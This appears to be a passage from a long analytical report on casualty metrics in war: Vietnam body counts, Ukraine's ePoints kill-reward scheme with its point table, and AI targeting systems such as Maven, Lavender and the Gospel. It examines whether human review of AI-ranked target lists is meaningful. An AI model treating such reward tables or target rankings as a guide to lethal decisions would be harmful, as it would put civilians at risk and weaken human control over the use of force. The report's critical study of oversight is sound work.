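Army officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months. Building roads or trust in a government takes longer than that, but a battalion commander could raise the body count within weeks, and the superiors who read it also wrote his performance evaluation. Askonas reports that officers raised their numbers by counting the same dead twice and going on unnecessary missions. Double counting only falsified the record, while the unnecessary missions killed people whose deaths did nothing for the war. Better auditing would not have caught those missions, because their body counts were accurate.

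For his 1977 book *The War Managers*, retired Army general Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said the body count was often inflated. The survey collected opinions after the fighting and did not audit the counts, but the generals had been in the chain of command that reported the counts and had little to gain by discrediting them.

Askonas nevertheless concludes that the American totals were probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20%, based on later knowledge of North Vietnamese casualties. Both findings can be true because infantry patrols had the most opportunity to exaggerate, but the largest share of the total came from artillery and bombing, where the assessments were more conservative. Some enemy soldiers also died where no American could count them. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a national total and still make the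 counts useless for comparing two battalion commanders, which is how the Army's promotion system used them.

During Operation Speedy Express in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 prisoners in the Mekong Delta, but captured only 748 weapons, or one for about every 15 reported dead. This gap doesn't by itself prove that the dead were unarmed, because surviving fighters often carry weapons away and bombs bury or destroy others. However, *Vietnam War body count controversy* cites a U.S. Army inspector general's estimate of 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties in the operation. If all of these were deaths and the division counted every one as an enemy soldier, civilians would make up between 46% and 64% of its body count. The true share could be lower, because "casualties" may include the wounded and the division may have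 left some civilians out of its count.

Pacification officials were furious because the operation undid years of their work. Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command. Other officers must have seen that high body counts were rewarded. Philip Caputo, a Marine officer who later became a journalist, recalled that his unit's task was to kill as many communists as possible rather than to take ground.

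### Why favourable ratios did not bring victory

If the true figure for 1967 was 20% below the estimate, or about 65,000 deaths instead of 81,000, the correction would change the answer to the crossover equation only if the enemy's replacements fell between those two numbers. Askonas places the bigger mistake on the other side of the equation, where American commanders vastly underestimated the casualties North Vietnam would accept and its ability to limit them by refusing battle. The enemy therefore controlled its replacements and, to a large extent, its losses.

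Killing soldiers also did not keep an area secure. Badly damaged Viet Cong units could wait for the Americans to leave and then carry on, because the South Vietnamese forces responsible for holding the area varied greatly in quality and commitment. Gregory Escobar, a U.S. Army major who studied the 1967 campaign for a staff college thesis, argues that attrition made the countryside less secure and alienated its people without affecting the southern communists. If he is right, the effort to increase enemy losses did harm that the loss counts did not measure.

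The Tet Offensive of 1968 is the clearest example. *The In-Country War* calls it a colossal military failure for the communists but the turning point of the war, because its scale destroyed the American public's confidence that victory was near. The weighted objective would probably have scored Tet as a great American success.

The United States may have had no good option in Vietnam, as Westmoreland's defenders suggest, and none of this shows that another strategy would have won. According to Askonas, Westmoreland had concluded that pacification would fail unless the Americans also destroyed the enemy's large units, and the body count was in principle useful information about that part of the war. Askonas blames the use of the count as a target, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

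### How a Ukrainian drone strike earns equipment

Ukraine has rewarded loss counts with supplies instead of promotion. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually known as ePoints, began as a trial in August 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov helped devise it as digital minister and later served as defence minister for about half a year, until July 2026.

A team films its strike. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), and the second often comes from a surveillance drone that films the body or the wreck. Analysts in Kyiv then check the footage, decide whether the target was hit or destroyed, and award points to the unit. The unit spends them in an online shop, Brave1 Market, which had more than 1,600 products when the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* described it. The manufacturer delivers the order and the defence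 ministry pays.

Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year, and that more than 400 units received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and other systems. Units still receive ordinary central supplies alongside the scheme.

Ukraine classifies the full list of point values, but officials and soldiers have disclosed many of them. The table uses values from autumn 2025 reported in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, 2025). The last column divides each value by 1.3 points, which Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's unmanned forces, gave in June 2025 as the price of a basic attack drone.

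| Result | Points | Basic attack drones this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | 6 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | 9 |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | 12 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | 19 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 15 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 31 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 | 54 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | 92 |

Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, estimated that Ukraine needs at least two attack drones for every Russian infantryman. At these prices, a team that uses two drones to kill one soldier earns enough to buy nine more drones. Fedorov called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" in The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). The system sends drones to units that have shown they can use them, but a good unit in a quiet sector earns little, even though it may badly need drones a month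 later.

None of the disclosed values deducts anything for Ukrainian losses, so w in the weighted objective is zero, as it was for the Red aircraft in the British simulation. A planner trained on this table alone would have neither a soldier's own reasons for staying alive nor a commander's other orders.

### Changing the weights

Ukrainian units earned two points for killing a Russian soldier when the scheme began, six from October 2024 and 12 after a further increase in 2025. Barker dates the last increase to May, but Laichter dates it to September, which fits the other evidence better. The BBC still gave the value as six around August 2025. Brovdi's former brigade earned a little over 25,000 points in May for some 6,500 targets, including 2,221 soldiers. At 12 points a kill, the soldiers alone could have earned it almost 27,000.

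The Russian army had begun sending forward one, two or three infantrymen at a time and keeping its vehicles well back. Doubling the points for a dead soldier made infantry a more attractive target relative to tanks. A destroyed tank still earned 40 points, but that now equalled just over three dead soldiers instead of nearly seven. On 4 December 2026 the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for a jet-powered attack drone as for the usual propeller-driven one. Since March 2026 it has also offered extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems, hoping to find tactics that other units can copy.

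Officials say that these changes work. According to Euromaidan Press' summary of *Politico*'s reporting, Fedorov says that raising a soldier's value from two points to six doubled the number of enemies destroyed within a month. The Guardian reports that drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as in the previous October, and attributes this partly to the increase from six points to 12. But the number of participating units also rose, from 95 in August to 400. A higher reward also gives teams a reason to film and submit strikes they would have made anyway, so verified losses can rise faster than actual losses.

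Evidence about the choice of targets is a little better. *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026) reproduces a Business Insider report on the subject. In it, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now studies lessons from the fighting, says the points are "absolutely" sending soldiers after different targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, agrees that units have more reason to attack barracks and trucks far behind the front. She treats the points as one of several causes, along with new drones and better planning.

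### Fifty thousand a month

Ukraine's leaders have set a national target that closely resembles the crossover point. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, because that would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) quotes Fedorov's 20 January version of the target, to "kill 50,000 Russians per month". The two targets differ because losses usually include the wounded.

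The next table shows the number of verified strikes each month. October's figure comes from Ukrinform's *У жовтні Сили оборони ліквідували майже 24 тисячі російських загарбників*, November's from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops* and December's from ArmyInform's *Record ‘ePoints’*.

| Month | Official figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
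| September 2025 | 18,000 | Killed or wounded by drone teams in the scheme |
| December 2025 | 33,019 | Drone strikes on personnel |
| March 2026 | over 35,300 | Killed or seriously wounded |
| October 2026 | over 41,000 | Soldiers hit, of whom nearly 24,000 killed |
| November 2026 | over 51,000 | Verified strikes on personnel |

November's total of more than 50,000 is a count of strikes, not deaths. If the share killed was the same as in October, about 30,000 soldiers died, which would meet Zelensky's target but fall well short of Fedorov's.

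Ukraine's General Staff, which also uses unit reports and intelligence, put Russian losses in November at 68,104 killed and wounded. Militarnyi's *Russian Army Lost a Record 68,000 Troops in November* (2026) calls this the highest monthly figure of the war. Video supports about three quarters of that total. h.ua's *Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), a news digest, says that Western governments estimated nearly 70,000 killed and seriously wounded. These governments support Ukraine and may share some of its intelligence, so their estimate is only partly independent. The digest also gives the General Staff's total for the first eleven months of 2026 as 449,404, or roughly 41,000 a month. By that count, average monthly Russian losses were below Zelensky's target, although November's far exceeded it.

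Russia has suffered heavy losses while its advance has slowed sharply. Russian forces took 4,336 square kilometres in 2025, an average of about 360 a month. In November 2026 their net gain was under 20 square kilometres, according to *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Grenada Chronicle. This slowdown is the best evidence that attrition is helping Ukraine, because stopping the advance is itself one of Ukraine's goals.

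It is much less clear how much the points contributed to the rise in Russian losses. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports the view of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps that rigid Russian orders and deadlines are partly to blame for the losses around Dobropillia, in eastern Ukraine. A junior commander with a deadline cannot call off a failing attack. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when trees offer less cover.

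Outside analysts interviewed in May were cautious about what the losses would achieve. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment said that Russia could not build up reserves at that rate of loss, but that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady thought that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would still not run out of them. Emil Kastehelmi of the Finnish group Black Bird noted that nobody knows how many of the wounded return to the front. The official count includes those soldiers as losses, even though they count as replacements in the crossover equation when they return.

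### Where AI comes in

People still judge the claimed hits. The analysts the BBC met review thousands a day and find hidden artillery the hardest to assess. AI is involved mainly through the rewards and the data. Units earn points for strikes with drones whose software recommends targets and steers the last moments of flight, so the scheme encourages them to adopt such drones.

Each verified strike also adds to a record in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield-management system. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that developers are using this data to train AI models. Good footage of real strikes is rare and valuable, but the record contains only what units chose to film and submit, and the points influenced what they attacked. A model that learned target selection from it could reproduce the points system's 2025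 priorities even if no one wrote them into its reward function.

### What soldiers gain and what they complain about

Zhluktenko calls the points "a lifeline". His regiment can use them to buy the drone its operators know, instead of taking whatever the ministry sends. Scott Boston of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, says the military and manufacturers can learn from these purchases which equipment soldiers want. A soldier from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that his exhausted comrades found the scheme a decent motivation. The scheme would still have these benefits if it awarded points for something other than losses.

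The video record may also help enforce the law. Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two U.S. Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that footage of each attack deters unlawful strikes and preserves evidence of any that occur. They concede that a unit might not submit a questionable strike, or might attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points. They also worry that a game-like reward trivialises killing. Their legal case is strongest if units must submit all their footage, including footage of strikes for which they claim no points.

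Units compete with each other for points. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that they spend too much time claiming each other's hits and sometimes attack vehicles that others have already disabled. The second habit is easy to understand because the table awards another 20 points for destroying a damaged tank. This might be worth doing if Russian mechanics could repair the tank, but the unit earns the same points if they could not. Fedorenko, who praises the scheme, admitted in 24 Канал's *Кращий міністр,* (2026) that units partly compete for targets.

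Some useful work earns no points. A pilot known as Red told Barker that another team had beaten his to an armoured vehicle, so his team burned the log raft that the vehicle was towing. Rafts carry soldiers across rivers, and the team destroyed this one even though the list gave no points for rafts. Fedorenko and another commander likewise say that orders come before points, and that competition stops when the Russians launch an offensive. Commanders of highly ranked units have an interest in saying so, but a planner with a fixed reward has no rule that lets an order override the score.

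Barker also found that some infantry units had created drone teams to earn equipment. Ukraine is short of infantry to hold the front line, and none of the published values rewards a unit for holding a trench. Creating drone teams may still be a sensible use of soldiers in a war that drones dominate.

Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing him because Ukraine can exchange a prisoner for one of its own. Even a team certain of a 12-point kill would score more on average by attempting a capture if the chance of success were above 10%, assuming the soldier escaped whenever the attempt failed. A plain loss count gives no reason to prefer capture. However, a capture takes time and cooperation, and the chance may last only seconds. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes footage in which a Russian soldier sees a drone, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before it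 kills him. Someone who runs has not clearly surrendered, but the operator had very little time to tell. A dead soldier also earns four points more than a wounded one, which creates a worse incentive to kill the wounded, since the law forbids attacks on soldiers whose wounds have put them out of the fight. Barker and the BBC report no case of a unit doing this for points.

### Honest counts and the wrong goal

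Ukraine has fixed much of what was wrong with counting in Vietnam. American officers reported the numbers by which their superiors judged them, while Ukrainian units must convince reviewers in another city with video. Video review would have made it much harder for the 9th Infantry Division to claim 10,899 enemy dead, although a commander could still have sent a patrol on a pointless mission and filmed the result.

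Ukraine also changes its weights every few months, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for an incomplete reward. The cabinet agrees on the weights and can adjust them when soldiers complain or the Russians change tactics. Westmoreland's headquarters had many measures besides loss counts, but no comparable way to make them matter to a battalion commander on a six-month tour.

Inflicting losses is a more reasonable goal for Ukraine than it was for the Americans in Vietnam, because Russia is trying to take ground and has to expose soldiers to do it, while the Viet Cong could hide and wait. But Russia can also limit its losses by slowing down. Its assaults around Dobropillia fell from an average of 30 a day in October to 17 in November, and it had earlier replaced armoured attacks with infiltration, partly to save manpower. It could also offset losses by mobilising more men.

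Even a well-verified count of losses cannot establish how long Russia will keep accepting them. The record months of October and November coincided with talks in Abu Dhabi, when the 1st Azov Corps says Moscow wanted to show battlefield success. The corps interprets heavy losses as a sign that an enemy is willing to sacrifice resources for immediate political goals. If so, 68,104 casualties in a month are evidence of Russia's determination as well as of damage to its army.

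## AI planning and targeting systems in recent wars

Targeting software influences soldiers before a strike by affecting which targets they see and in what order, while body counts and ePoints influence them through rewards afterward. The best-documented example of such software is the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in Operation Epic Fury, their air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Most public information about Maven comes from the Pentagon, which runs it, and Palantir, which builds it.

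### How Maven takes a target from sensor to strike

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to have software search drone video for objects of interest. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American research institute CSIS, describes how Maven works now, based on official demonstrations, company documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The table lists the main steps.

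| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map | Decide which sources to collect and connect |
| Detection | Draws a box around a possible target and labels it | Check the label |
| Nomination | Builds a ranked list of targets | Choose targets from the list |
| Weapon pairing | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons | Pick one |
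| Approval | Passes on the order | Review the strike and order it |
| Damage assessment | Shows video and images of the result | Judge the damage and whether to strike again |

Much of the gain in speed probably comes from the first step, gathering data. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the Iran campaign, was already feeding 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, cutting the time spent gathering data by a tenth would roughly quadruple the time for analysis. Software can therefore speed up a headquarters a great deal without making any military judgement.

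Weapon pairing is a version of the weapon-target assignment problem. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, Maven compares aircraft by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. CSIS does not list expected losses among the criteria.

Officials sometimes make this step sound much broader than it is. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven could go from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action" and then carry it out. He seems to have meant choosing a weapon for one target, not planning for a whole force.

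### What the language model did

Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as its language model during the campaign. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and help develop courses of action. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that Maven can summarise intelligence reports and draft potential courses of action. Drafting courses of action is closer to what a battalion staff means by planning, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran, so outsiders cannot tell whether a commander used a plan that a language model had drafted.

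The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, repeats reports that AI recommended hundreds of targets, ranked them and evaluated whether attacking them was legal. The legal evaluation, which the Brennan Center does not present as confirmed, would matter most because the same software would be proposing targets and helping to approve them.

At its peak, Maven processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text that a language model reads or writes) a day. American forces struck about 340 targets on an average day, which works out at nearly 60 million tokens per target. Most of the tokens were probably used for staff work other than targeting, but the usage figures don't include a breakdown by task.

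Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon when the Iran war began, because it would not drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude, so his order did not rule out its use in the war.

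### Checking the 13,000 targets

CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April. At a press briefing on 8 April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same figure for 38 days of combat, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). News organisations took the number from these officials, so their reports do not independently confirm it. The final total may be somewhat higher, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that American forces hit another 800 targets on the night before the ceasefire.

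It is harder to say how many of these strikes depended on Maven. The historian James Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, writes that Maven and Claude together made it possible to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes. The official wording is vaguer. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had "enabled" the strikes, which could mean that the software found most of the targets or merely kept track of them. Caine counted only 4,000 dynamic targets, which appear once aircraft are already in the air. Planners could have prepared the other 9,000 or so in advance, some of them years before the war.

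CSIS says that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. It gives no earlier figure for comparison, and the number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on its aircraft, its missiles and the target lists it already has. The other well-known claims about speed measure several different things:

| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
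|---|---|---|
| "Days into seconds" | Stanley, to Congress | "Targeting timelines", with no stated start or end |
| "Weeks to hours" | Stanley, in the same statement | Time to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region |
| Tenfold from computer vision, a further fivefold from language models | An unnamed intelligence official, in Manson's book | Targeting speed |
| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 | The output of one targeting cell, compared with one from the 2003 Iraq war |

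Stanley's two claims imply very different speedups. Cutting two days to ten seconds is a speedup of about 17,000 times, while cutting two weeks to four hours is a speedup of 84 times. The claims presumably describe different parts of the process. Lacey reverses the figures in the third row, crediting Maven with the fivefold gain and Claude with the tenfold one. Tech Brew applies the figure of 20 people to the war in Iran, although it comes from an exercise. Maven very probably sped up targeting, but none of these numbers measures how much it did so over Iran.

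The number of targets also doesn't measure the campaign's success. Caine estimated that American forces had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defence systems and sunk more than 90% of its regular fleet. Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026) notes that Iran could still fire on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, though ending this ability was one of the administration's main military objectives.

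The campaign also showed the problem with planning one battle without considering the next. In September Stanley said the war had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stock, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

### Warning aircraft about Iranian threats

One AI tool in the campaign served the other half of an attrition objective, reducing friendly losses. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the tool to a Senate committee in May 2026. Top-secret intelligence about threats often cannot go straight to a cockpit, because the crew's systems hold only information at a lower classification. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to convert the intelligence and send it on, while the AI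 tool took two or three seconds, with people on the loop, supervising it instead of handling each message.

A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres during this delay, so a warning about a missile battery could easily arrive after the drone had reached or passed it.

Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft", but he gave no number. Any number would depend on a guess about which aircraft Iran would otherwise have shot down. By mid-May, hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran, an F-15E fighter and an A-10. The claim is plausible. A false warning from the tool usually leads to a detour rather than a death, which is an unusual advantage over most military AI. The tool showed crews where the danger was, and they or their commanders decided what to do about it.

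### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

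In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had helped select the target (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). The military began an investigation that month but had released no results by July, when members of Congress were demanding them (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

In September American journalists obtained an account of the inquiry from officials involved in it. *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, gives the main points. Analysts had classed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible by 2018. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

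Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir thought was the military's job.

The officials blamed old images, faulty intelligence and staff cuts as well as people's reliance on Maven. They did not say that Maven had picked out the school, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI goes further than this evidence. Such errors also happened before AI was used for targeting. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on faulty maps and databases. But a faster system leaves less time for someone who knows better to catch an outdated entry, and the error at Minab happened on a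 day with more than 1,000 other targets.

The next table separates the main claims about AI in the campaign by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American forces used Maven to plan and coordinate strikes | Officials have said so on the record |
| People made every final decision to strike | Officials have said so, but have published no records of individual approvals |
| Maven used Claude during the campaign | News reports |
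| AI evaluated whether strikes were legal | News reports, with no published detail |
| Over-reliance on Maven contributed to the Minab strike | Officials describing an unreleased inquiry |
| Maven chose the school as a target without human involvement | No public evidence |

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths across the campaign. Photographs of wrecked civilian buildings show the damage but cannot show whether software contributed to it.

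### Lavender and the Gospel

Journalists have described Israel's systems in Gaza in more detail than Maven's use over Iran. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates how likely individuals are to be militants. Tech Brew reports a claim by Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, that one system could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously, roughly a 700-fold increase. In remarks The Guardian quoted in December 2023, Kochavi said the military attacked about half of those targets.

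The best-known account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, repeats the claim that some reviews took as little as 20 seconds and in practice only confirmed that the person was male. According to Just Security, operators often treated the machine's recommendations as if they were human decisions. Both draw on the earlier reporting, so they add little independent support.

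In Abraham's article, one officer says he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Lacey writes that Lavender found targets so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide, but ninety reviews at that pace take half an hour. Although the officer had other work, the number of targets alone did not force him to go so fast. His superiors evidently accepted that a longer look was unnecessary.

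In 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. This reply partly conflicts with the officers' account, but the military could have required an independent examination even if officers spent 20 seconds on it. Records of the reviews could show how common that was, but Israel has not published them.

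### Ukraine, Russia and NATO

Ukraine's DELTA system stores the strike data from the ePoints scheme and gives units a shared map of the enemy, drawn from drones, satellites and soldiers' reports. Another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, takes a target's location and proposes which guns in range should fire at it. This saves time and lets scattered guns fire together, but officers still decide what a brigade is trying to achieve.

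Russia has reportedly begun to introduce a similar system called Svod, which combines reports from drones, other sensors and units into one picture for commanders and forward troops. Project Ploughshares says one motive was that Russian officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements. Software may therefore change command most in armies where junior officers have had little freedom to decide. It could also leave them as constrained as before, following software instead of a superior.

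According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. NATO planned to have the software in use within 30 days.

No public evidence shows a fielded system choosing a whole tactical plan to maximise an exchange ratio. The systems used in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine mostly find and rank targets, match weapons to them, or speed up staff work. Some weapons act without people during an attack. A New York Times article from August 2026 describes a drone, guided entirely by AI, that killed three Ukrainians. But a drone can steer itself to a target without software planning the battle. A secret system that plans battles may exist, and one is easier to imagine now that Maven can draft courses of action.

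A force could also end up with an attrition plan that no software chose. If it receives a ranked list of targets every morning and works down from the top until it runs out of available aircraft, the ranking determines where the effort goes. People would approve each strike, but it might be that nobody asks what the strikes are meant to achieve together.

### When approval is still direction

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. The commission also placed Abraham's article on Lavender in the hearing's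 record.

The Pentagon says people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the campaign, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes how analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander decides. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the process of finding and striking a target and AI that controls it. Maven supports the process by his test, but the test does not distinguish an officer who studies a target for an hour from one who glances at it.

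The number of strikes is not enough to calculate how long people spent on each. An average of 340 targets a day is one every four minutes around the clock, and the first day's 1,000 is one every 86 seconds. But if 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have had more than an hour per target on an average day and nearly half an hour on the first. Planners also had time before the war to review many fixed targets. The Pentagon has not shown that its reviews were careful, and because it has published neither approval times nor rejection rates, critics cannot show that they were hasty.

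A longer review helps little if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 90 of those 100 are men. An officer who checks only that each target is male will catch ten of the mistakes and approve the other 90, whether he takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. At Minab, checking the 2019 note could have stopped the strike, but another hour with the same old image might not have helped. Reviewers meaningfully direct a strike only if they have information besides the software's display and their superiors will accept a refusal.

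Commanders can also direct targeting earlier, by setting the rules for the list. In Abraham's account, the Israeli military began to rely on Lavender's lists after it checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% accuracy. Whoever accepted that figure made the most important decision about thousands of people, and the officers who had 20 seconds for each name were mostly carrying it out. That was human direction, but it is easy to make such a decision once and then forget it. If militants swap phones or families flee, the lists can become less accurate while officers keep approving names at the same rate.

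A rejection rate would help show whether reviewers are doing more than carrying out an earlier decision, but it can be hard to interpret. Officers might reject 1% of nominations because the software is excellent or because they have stopped checking. Kochavi's figure that about half of the targets were attacked does not give a rejection rate, since Israel may have left the others alone for lack of aircraft or because they mattered less. A more useful record would give the reason for each rejection and note which approved targets later turned out to be wrong.

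Armed forces may not be keeping such a record. After reports that AI-enabled American strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If a military doesn't know which targets its software proposed, it cannot calculate how often its officers reject them.

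## What law and military policy reserve for humans

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, whatever software they use. American policy adds requirements, but most of them apply to weapons, so most of the rules on military autonomy do not cover planning software, even though it can shape an attack.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, is the best-known statement of the law on attacks. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding.

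Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian buildings. A working hospital therefore has to be left out of a planner's target table altogether, because if it were only given a low value, the planner might still recommend shelling it once the better targets were gone.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. Suppose six enemy soldiers at the river crossing are firing a mortar from a farmhouse where four civilians are sheltering. Shelling the house would probably kill all ten people, with no friendly losses. At dawn the mortar covers the only crossing site, and the division cannot move until the mortar stops firing. By noon another division has cut the enemy's supply road and nobody needs the crossing.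 The expected civilian harm and the exchange ratio of six enemy losses to none are the same at both times. But by noon the military advantage has almost disappeared, so a strike that a commander might reasonably have judged lawful at dawn would probably be unlawful.

The United States counts the safety of the attacking force as part of military advantage, so a commander judging whether an attack is proportionate may consider how many soldiers an enemy mortar would kill if it were left alone. A fixed penalty for each expected civilian death could not replace the commander's judgement, because the law sets no such number and a penalty that gave the right answer in the morning could give the wrong one later that day.

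The Protocol's main rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers as well as commanders. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A staff that works down a list of targets ranked by losses could break this last rule even if each strike would be lawful by itself, because the target that is safer for civilians might be far down the list or missing from it.

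The Protocol does not expressly require a human to make each of these decisions, but its duties fall on states and people, and software can neither take over those duties nor be tried for breaching them. The Protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A planner that changes how an army selects its attacks could arguably count as a new method, and would then need legal review even if it were not considered a weapon.

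### Directive 3000.09 and the gap around planners

The main American policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than keeping a person in the loop, and a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the wording as ambiguous as it had been in 2012.

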